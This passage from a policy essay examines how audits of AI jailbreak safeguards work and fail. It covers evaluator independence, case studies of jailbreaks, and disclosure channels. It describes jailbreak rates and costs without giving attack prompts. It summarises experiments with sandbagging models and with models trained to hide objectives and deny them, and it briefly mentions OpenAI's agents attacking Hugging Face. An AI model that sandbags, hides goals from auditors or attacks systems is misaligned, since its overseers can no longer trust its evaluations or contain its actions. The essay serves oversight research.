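The result applies best to claims that a second team can check. A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers, pay them from a levy on the industry, and have a second team rerun a fifth of their checks without warning. If an auditor had confirmed that a jailbreak no longer worked, the second team could try the jailbreak again. The benefit might be smaller than in Gujarat, because false reporting was routine there and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify their findings.

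Searches for unknown jailbreaks are much harder to check in this way. A backcheck at a factory measures the actual pollution, but a second search for jailbreaks might miss the same ones as the first. Even if it finds one the first team missed, the first team may have been unlucky rather than careless. A regulator therefore can't easily pay testers for accuracy. A tester who wants to please the developer doesn't need to lie, because when neither finds anything, a half-hearted search looks much like a thorough one.

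Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could apply this by having the developer weaken a classifier in some of the versions it gives to testers. Testers who kept missing the planted weakness would lose future work. This would expose lazy testers, but it wouldn't show how well diligent ones find kinds of jailbreak that nobody has thought of.

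### Volkswagen and tests that a company can anticipate

Honest auditors can still get the wrong answer if a company knows what their test will look like. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by testing the cars on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

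An AI developer usually knows which accounts its testers use and when they will test, so it could tighten the classifiers for those accounts, or for everyone until the tests end. The published reports on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 don't suggest that either developer did this. A more likely problem is that engineers block the attacks their regular testers favour and neglect others, which would improve the test results without much improving the safeguards.

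The equivalent of the road test would be to buy ordinary accounts and attack the public product at unannounced times. Auditors could start with attacks that failed in the official test. If many of them worked on the public product, the testers had probably examined a different system from the one customers use. Auditors also need ordinary accounts to test account bans fairly, because a developer won't normally ban its official testers. But these tests may break the developer's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do them in good faith.

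The Volkswagen comparison has the same limit as the Gujarat one. The road test measured how much the cars polluted, but a surprise test that finds no jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist.

### Who pays the evaluators and who approves their reports

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

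Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing significant commercial ties of this kind. An auditor that does other business with its client can lose far more than the audit fee by upsetting that client. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed in scandal.

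OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The companies have also negotiated over what evaluators may publish. Two unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

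Some details of jailbreaks should be redacted, since nobody should publish a working attack before the developer has fixed it. But it would seldom help an attacker to know how many jailbreaks an evaluator found, how serious they were or how long they took to find. An evaluator's contract should protect the right to publish at least those facts.

Auditors also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor. Employees at Boeing also felt pressure before the 737 MAX crashes. According to Brundage and colleagues, 39%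 of those who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

### Time, staff and money

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, so it could assign them at random. Random assignment would help less in AI if only two or three organisations were qualified to test a particular safeguard.

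The companies' fear of leaks could make the shortage worse. One of Reuters' sources says the companies are discussing a rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets, but each company would need its own team, and fewer evaluators could compare safeguards across the industry.

Some testers also say they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send. If five teams share a limit of 1,000 attempts a day for five days, each team gets 1,000 attempts, too few to rule out rare jailbreaks. The GPT-5.6 testers had more than a month, so conditions vary between releases.

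Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the short deadlines and limited access arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers therefore have to "stay on their good side", he told Axios. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give auditors from 2028, would reduce that pressure, though less so for testers who aren't conducting the official audit.

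Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a smart model with harmful goals could cause damage before its release. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports his concern. But his argument is about what models do by themselves. The case for testing during training is weaker for jailbreaks, because developers may still be adjusting the classifiers and account monitoring shortly before launch.

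Starting earlier would still give jailbreak testers more time. They could learn how the model responds, try attacks that worked on its predecessor, and report weaknesses while the developer can still change the training. They would then need to repeat their best attacks on the finished product with all its safeguards on.

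## Whether audits would have caught past failures

After a jailbreak makes the news, people often claim that a proper audit would have caught it. Checking that claim requires knowing which audit they mean.

### Replaying a case

A fair assessment of whether an audit would have caught a past failure starts by specifying the rule in force, what the auditor could see, and the date. It then goes through the four steps in order, from coverage to a fix.

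"Would an audit have caught Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5?" is too vague to answer. It is easier to estimate whether five testers with two weeks of grey-box access in late May 2026 would have found it, and whether Anthropic would then have delayed the launch.

A hypothetical auditor testing in May could use only attacks and tools that existed in May. The time left before launch also limits what could have been repaired. Anthropic needed about two weeks to develop and test its fix, so a jailbreak found three days before launch would probably still have worked on launch day unless Anthropic had postponed the release.

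Considering each step separately also shows where a better audit would help. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers had a 50% chance of finding Amazon's jailbreak, and that Anthropic then had a 10% chance of judging it serious and, if it did, a 90% chance of fixing it in time. The audit would have had about a 4.5% chance of stopping the jailbreak. If testers had been certain to find it, that chance would have risen only to 9%. Better testing adds little whenever the developer is likely to dismiss the finding.

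### Why past cases mislead

Hindsight makes jailbreaks look easier to find than they were. Someone who knows the technique can design a test that finds it in minutes, and tends to think that any competent tester would have tried it. One remedy is to have testers file their test plans with a regulator before each release. After a failure, anyone could check whether the plan included that kind of attack.

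Successful audits also attract less attention than failed ones. Suppose new models have 100 serious jailbreaks and audits stop 80 of them. The public hears only about some of the other 20, so the audits look useless despite an 80% success rate. Famous cases are therefore useful for learning how audits fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

Comparing audited developers with the rest has a different problem, which is that it can't separate the effect of outside testing from the effect of everything else these companies did. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of jailbreaking varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which had weeks of outside testing. But their developers had also invested heavily in safeguards, and a company that is confident in its safeguards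 may be more willing to let outsiders attack them.

### Four cases

The table below shows how two kinds of check apply to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok's image tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Chinese open-weight model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026. Grok's image tool let people on the social network X make sexual images of real people, including children.

In the document audit, an auditor compares the developer's records with its own written policies. In the hands-on test, five people attack the finished system for two weeks before release and can see any classifier decisions. They start with plain requests and existing attacks, then develop their own. In both cases, the developer receives the findings and decides what to do.

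| Case | Did a rule cover it at the time? | Would a document audit have found the problem? | Would a hands-on test have found it? | Would the developer have judged it serious? | Would the developer have fixed it or delayed the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Partly. The EU required adversarial testing but couldn't yet enforce this | No. The technique was probably in nobody's records | Perhaps. Amazon needed two days at most | Probably not. Anthropic called it minor even after the government objected | Probably not, since Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks |
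| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Partly, for the same reason | It could have shown which reported jailbreaks were still unfixed | Yes. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | Yes. OpenAI worked to fix them | Partly. OpenAI improved the safeguards and released the model with more jailbreaks likely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | Unclear. It depends on the model's size and where the company offered it | Only if the company had promised to test for jailbreaks | Almost certainly. A public jailbreak worked unchanged | Unknown | Possible before release, but not in copies people had already downloaded |
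| Grok's image tool, January 2026 | Yes, under the EU's rules for large platforms, if Grok counts as part of X | It could have noticed that X's annual risk reports left Grok out | Almost certainly. Simple requests worked | Doubtful. X rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk | Technically easy, but X had rejected an earlier auditor's advice |

Fable 5 had already undergone more outside testing than most laws require. A document audit would mostly have confirmed that this testing took place and that Anthropic's other precautions were working, including a new rule to keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The audit would not have revealed a technique that the testers had missed.

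The audit might still have helped in the argument that followed, because an auditor who had read UK AISI's results could have told officials before the launch what the phrase "no universal jailbreak" covered.

GPT-5.6 Sol isn't a failure in the same sense, because no known disaster followed its release, but it is relevant because outsiders found serious jailbreaks before release. A second team might have found more, but finding jailbreaks was already the most successful of the four steps. An auditor could have added more by testing each jailbreak on UK AISI's list against the product that customers received.

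### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: easy to find, hard to require

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but complied 98–100% of the time when they used jailbreaks. This held in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

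None of the three jailbreaks required much skill. One took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. Somebody had already shared it on social media for use on the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

Before V4-Pro was released, a tester would have had good reason to expect old jailbreaks to work on it, and to try them first. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, and all 50 worked. If a jailbreak succeeds 98% of the time and attempts are independent, a tester who tried it on two requests would miss it only once in 2,500 tests.

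V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a test that used only plainly worded requests. It could therefore have been certified under a rule that requires "testing" but doesn't require testers to attempt jailbreaks, even though it was one of the easiest models to jailbreak.

It is much less clear that any rule would have made DeepSeek run a better test. The EU's testing requirement may not have covered the model and wasn't yet enforceable, and American law required such a test only from developers that had promised one.

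The timing of an audit also matters more for an open-weight model. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded, so an audit after release would have come too late for those.

If an audit had found the public jailbreak before release, the developer could have trained the model to resist it. The effect would have been limited, because anyone able to retrain the model could have undone that training. It would still have stopped people who can only copy a prompt from social media. That group is probably large, so the training would have been worthwhile.

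### Grok's image tool: an audit that reached no conclusion

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could upload a photo of a real person and have the Grok chatbot alter it to show the person undressed or in a sexual pose. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children that people made and spread this way.

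Unlike the other three cases, this one happened on a platform that already had to undergo independent audits. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to have an outside firm audit their compliance every year. They must also carry out an extra assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

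On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), X had to send the Commission an "ad hoc risk assessment report" on Grok's functions before deploying them, but the announcement doesn't state whether X did so. The Commission stressed in The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* that opening a case doesn't prejudge its outcome, and the investigation was still open in early December.

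Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. The omission suggests that X wasn't treating Grok as a major source of risk, but it doesn't prove that X skipped the extra assessment, which would have been a separate document. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

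*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on how X met its duties to assess and reduce risks. Among the auditors of the 19 services in the first round, only FTI did so. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

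BDO's audit ran from August 2024 to June 2025, before the scandal. X had already been using Grok since 2024, including to let people generate images, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). But BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) reaches no conclusion on ten of X's duties, including the main ones on assessing and reducing risk. BDO explained that the Commission was investigating those duties and held evidence that BDO couldn't see.

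The firm was following guidance from an industry group of auditors, as other firms do. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors again declined to judge areas under investigation. This practice means that auditors give the least scrutiny to the platforms that most worry regulators.

Albert suspects that X expected the new auditor to withhold its opinion. He is inferring X's motive, and he notes that some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for AI audits that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Such terms would have made it harder for X to replace FTI because of its findings, but they wouldn't have made X follow FTI's advice.

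Most auditors in the first round checked only companies' procedures. Albert gives the example of the extra assessment before a company launches a risky new feature. At least three auditors advised companies to write clearer policies on when to carry out this assessment, but didn't judge whether a particular feature should already have had one. An auditor who took that approach to X might have asked for a better policy without testing Grok.

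The DSA allows auditors to judge whether safeguards work, though few have done so. In 2026 the auditor FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and found that the shopping site AliExpress hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe goods worked well enough.

The Grok case differs from a jailbreak because people got the images with simple requests, so in most cases they apparently had no safeguard to get past. Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built". A missing safeguard is far easier to find than a jailbreak, because the tester only has to ask for something the system should refuse. A test using plain requests would have exposed Grok's image tool within minutes, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have passed it perfectly. A rule therefore needs to require both the plain-request test, which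 costs almost nothing, and a test for jailbreaks.

The legal question also depends on which date's rules the auditor applies. In January 2026, an auditor had to ask whether X had properly assessed and reduced its risks. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026, so an auditor reviewing the same case under the new rule could ask whether the tool was legal at all.

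### Planting weaknesses and counting how many auditors find

Judging whether an audit would have caught a past failure will always involve some guesswork about what people would have done. Experimenters can avoid much of it by planting a weakness in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. The experimenters know in advance what the auditors should find, and they can count successes as well as failures.

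Samuel Marks and co-authors ran such an experiment in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) built on that work with a harder version. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during a test. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team, which didn't know which was which, had to identify the sandbaggers.

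The auditors first had 160 person-hours, during which they could question the five models and examine their activations but not retrain them. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly classifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

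This result is a reason not to assume that a skilled team with good access will find what it is looking for. But it comes from only one team and five models. If auditors classify two out of five models correctly, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The first team was also trying hard to deceive the second, which most developers presumably aren't doing to their auditors.

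False alarms are a smaller problem in the search for jailbreaks than in the search for hidden abilities, because a tester who finds a jailbreak can demonstrate it. When a model does badly on a test, it may be hiding an ability or may lack it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how auditors miss problems than about how often they would raise false alarms over jailbreaks.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment by using an AI system as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to it. The AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

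With ordinary chat access, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did less well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or misread, so deeper access may add little unless auditors know how to use it.

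Results varied widely around the averages. With chat access alone, the auditor identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17. Results also depended on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. A single figure for an auditor's sensitivity could therefore be badly wrong for the kind of weakness that matters.

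Neither experiment tested jailbreaks, but a similar one could. A developer might make 30 copies of a system, each with a different gap in its safeguards, and give them to testers along with some unaltered copies. If the testers found 21 of the 30 gaps, their estimated sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 85%. If a model had a 95% chance of having a universal jailbreak before testing and those testers found none, the chance would fall to between 74% and 90%. If the testers instead found 70 of 100 gaps, the confidence interval for their sensitivity would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

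AuditBench suggests that planted gaps may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Developers could partly solve this by testing auditors on real jailbreaks they have already fixed. For example, OpenAI could restore a system as it stood before the company fixed one of UK AISI's jailbreaks, and give it to testers who had never heard of the jailbreak. This test would still leave out weaknesses that nobody has found yet, which may be the hardest to find.

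### Comparing deeper and lighter audits

Planting weaknesses in a model tests whether auditors find them, but not whether audits make the public safer. To test that, a regulator would have to compare models that had different audits.

Careful developers invest more in safeguards and also invite more testing, and random assignment would separate the effects of the two. A regulator could choose by lot which new releases get only a document audit and which also get a month of hands-on testing. After release, an independent team would attack every model with the same methods, time and budget. Counting only public jailbreaks would be a poor substitute, because popular models attract more attackers.

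The main difficulty is the small number of releases. Suppose the independent team jailbreaks half of the models that had document audits and a quarter of those that had hands-on tests. The experiment would need about 58 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. A handful of leading developers might take years to produce that many. The regulator could reach the number sooner by assigning the depth of testing separately for each domain of a release, such as biology or cyber. But a repair in one domain might improve safeguards in another, which would make the two kinds of audit look more alike than they are.

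In 2028, Illinois will begin requiring audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, but not of smaller ones. Researchers could measure how hard both groups' models are to jailbreak before and after the requirement begins, though this comparison would be less reliable than an experiment.

Suppose that between 2027 and 2028 the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak rises from $1,000 to $4,000 for the audited developers' models, and from $500 to $1,000 for other developers' models. The audits might account for the additional doubling in the audited group. This assumes that the cost would otherwise have risen at the same rate in both groups, which is doubtful because the audited developers have far more money to spend on safeguards. Several measurements from before 2028 would show whether the cost was already rising faster for their models.

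Those measurements have to come from 2027 or earlier, and they can't be collected later because developers change and withdraw their models. FAR.AI and Gray Swan already publish such comparisons, but they would need to include more of the smaller developers. Companies may improve their safeguards during 2027 to prepare for their first audit, which would make the audits' effect look smaller than it was.

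The Illinois audits will mainly check whether companies follow their own frameworks. If models are no harder to jailbreak after 2028, that would be evidence against relying on compliance audits, but it would show little about audits in which outsiders attack the safeguards.

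## How rules can allow for jailbreaks that testing misses

Even thorough audits will miss some jailbreaks. Rules can reduce how many they miss by setting a standard for the tests, and can limit the harm a missed jailbreak does before someone finds and blocks it.

### A floor of known attacks

DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with a jailbreak that people were already sharing on social media. A rule could prevent that kind of failure by requiring every frontier model to withstand a set of known attacks.

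Timm and colleagues propose such a floor, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 covers the 67 building blocks from their comparison and the combinations of them. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these types reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use, such as monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and filtering requests and answers separately. The strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests took more than a year to develop, so a law might have to give other companies time to develop comparable ones.

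The test is cheap. FAR.AI's average costs imply that it spent about $3,700 to run 1,000 random attacks on Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 to do the same on Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting staff. A regulator could run fewer attacks. If 1.8% of random attacks are universal jailbreaks, as they were for Gemini, a sample of 300 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one.

A law would need more exact wording than "reasonable" and "reliably". If it used FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, for example, it would allow a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests.

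Developers could also train their models to resist the published building blocks and neglect everything else. Testers can make this harder by drawing new combinations each time and keeping some building blocks secret. But the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and GPT-5.5 withstood FAR.AI's tests after UK AISI had jailbroken it.

Passing a test can therefore create false confidence. A company may advertise its result, and a customer may then connect the model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that a good result isn't a certificate of safety, but a company can easily leave that warning out of a press release. Failing this test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing is only modest evidence of strong ones, so a regulator could publish failures without certifying passes. It could also refuse to let developers use a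 pass as a defense in court. Dropping the test would leave customers to rely on the developer's own claims, which are probably no more cautious.

The minimum standard works poorly for open-weight models, because most of the recommended defences run only on the developer's servers. A strict standard might effectively ban developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Exempting open-weight models would leave the models that are easiest to misuse available to attackers.

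### Reporting how hard testers looked

A report that testers found "no universal jailbreak" could be based on two days of testing or two months. A rule could require developers to publish how many hours testers worked, what access they had, how they defined success, how many jailbreaks they found, and how many still worked on launch day.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass a model's safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. It also recommends reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests, because a developer could otherwise look secure by having its model refuse almost everything.

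*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Suppose two models each cost $5,000 to jailbreak, but one can only write routine phishing emails and the other can find software flaws that no other model can. The second needs much better protection, and a regulator can see this only by comparing both sets of results. GovAI similarly wants safeguard requirements to rise as a model gives more help with biological weapons.

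However, a legal minimum for the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak would be unreliable. FAR.AI's figures for finding a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 range from $24 to $206, depending on the method of calculation. A developer could also make its safeguards look expensive to break by hiring weak testers. A regulator would get fairer results by choosing the testers itself and giving them the same time and access for every model.

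Publishing these figures would show attackers which model is cheapest to jailbreak, which they can also find out by comparing models themselves. Secrecy would therefore mostly keep the information from customers. FAR.AI publishes its cost estimates, removes operational details from the public report, and gives the full version to developers and government bodies.

### Testing again when safeguards change

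Two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic replaced its biology classifier with a much less restrictive one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests. The announcement doesn't report how the new classifier performed against jailbreaks, and the red-teaming before launch tested a different classifier.

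A rule could require developers to rerun every jailbreak they have logged after any change to a safeguard. These tests are mostly automatic and would show whether an old attack works again. After a large change, such as an 85% drop in fallbacks, the rule could also require experts to search again for jailbreaks. GovAI recommends assessing each major version of a product separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

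The rule would delay changes to safeguards, which could be dangerous if a developer had to wait two weeks before blocking a newly discovered jailbreak. It could let developers tighten safeguards immediately and test them afterwards, but require them to test before loosening any. But some changes do both, since a retrained classifier may block one kind of attack better and another worse. Developers might also put off useful improvements to avoid the cost of a new test, so the rule should require only the automatic rerun for small changes.

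### Checking who the user is

Strict safeguards block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health and education. The company said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular-design requests to a weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their work.

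A classifier usually can't determine from a request whether the person making it works at a vaccine laboratory. If a developer verifies its users, it can set looser safeguards for professionals than for everyone else. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for this purpose. In cybersecurity, Anthropic expects to keep blocking work such as exploit development on Fable 5 until it can better ensure that only trusted people have access.

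Restricting access also limits the damage from a jailbreak that testers missed, because fewer people can use it. A staged release restricts access temporarily by starting with a small group. It may also reveal jailbreaks, but only if the early users look for them. Vetted biologists who use the AI only for biology would probably find none. If one attack in 100,000 works, 1,000 users who each try 50 attacks together have about a 39% chance of finding one that works.

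Identity checks exclude some of the people who would benefit most, such as security staff at small companies or scientists without a well-known employer. They also require users to give up some privacy, and they can fail because criminals steal accounts and a vetted organisation may have a dishonest employee. GovAI therefore recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

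### Searching after release

Testing has to continue after a model's release because new jailbreak techniques keep appearing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that FAR.AI already tests released models for governments, including the EU's AI Office. A permanent team could attack the public product from ordinary accounts, try each newly published technique, and report what works.

The public is exposed for as long as it takes to find a jailbreak and then fix it. If testers find one after 10 days instead of 30, and the repair takes 14 days, exposure falls from 44 days to 24. Finishing the repair a day sooner helps as much as finding the jailbreak a day sooner. Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A rule could set deadlines by severity, requiring an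 immediate temporary block for the worst cases and allowing more time for a lasting repair.

Monitoring needs records of what users did. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and acknowledges that this is a real drawback with customers. A hospital or law firm may not accept this requirement.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

Outsiders will find many of the jailbreaks that testers miss, but they often have nowhere suitable to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the main developers' arrangements in August 2026:

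| Developer | Where a finder can report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Finders must apply, and must keep all findings confidential |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme | Finders must apply, and need consent to publish even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid; finders must agree the timing before they publish |
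| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal form in the product | No space to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Safety email address | Bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated channel | Jailbreaks fall outside its disclosure programme |

OpenAI also has a public bounty programme for safety problems, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that it excludes jailbreaks. The company handles those through occasional private campaigns.

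Coverage is even less consistent among the many companies that sell AI products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors, found 96 that offered no way to report a security flaw, even by email. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

Developers may not reply even to reports sent to an official address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore such reports because a written record could later help someone prove negligence in court. They don't show that this happened at SpaceXAI, where the safety team may have been too small to respond. A rule could remove this incentive to ignore reports by requiring developers to acknowledge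 each one within a few days and record what they did about it.

### Confidentiality and legal protection

Confidentiality agreements are meant to stop a working jailbreak from spreading before the developer has blocked it. But the agreements for the CBRN programmes can bind researchers indefinitely, and may also prevent them from telling a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. A researcher who won't sign can stay silent or publish the jailbreak for anyone to use.

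Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. Finders would still keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This seems a sensible compromise because the public can learn that a jailbreak existed without learning how to repeat it.

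Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, describes a safe harbour as central to a proposal that one of its staff wrote with 33 other experts. Criminals might claim to be researchers, so a safe harbour should cover only people who stop once they have demonstrated the problem, report it promptly and don't use it to harm anyone.

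A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution, which matters most when possessing the evidence may be illegal. Someone who discovers that a model makes sexual images of children could commit an offence by saving one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found only one with guidance on such material. Legislation could protect researchers from prosecution and set out clearly what to keep and whom to contact.

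### Why software is an imperfect guide

The security industry has handled reports of software flaws for decades. Usually, the finder stays silent for a few months while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has helped finders reach all the affected companies and agree on a publication date, so that no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

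This works because a software repair usually closes the flaw. But a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave close variations working, so publishing the original can show attackers where to look. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

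Both sides have some evidence. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs, but OpenAI's later repairs to Astra stopped variations on old attacks. Even if Google is right about the repairs, its argument is a better case for a longer period of secrecy than for having no programme, because a developer can't start long-term work on a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

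A jailbreak may also work on models from several developers, which makes it harder to choose a publication date. If each of three developers has an independent 90% chance of finishing its repair in time, the chance that all three finish in time is about 73%. With six developers, it is about 53%. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, some copies will never receive a repair. Coordinators could publish the number of findings, their severity and the repair times on a fixed date, and hold back the methods for longer.

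Jailbreaks also succeed only some of the time, whereas many software flaws behave the same way on every attempt. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports include how often the bad output appears. An engineer could then judge how many times to retry.

### One report for every affected developer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an agreed period, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a developer-supported fund, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. Those statistics would help auditors, who currently have little outside information to compare with a developer's own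 log.

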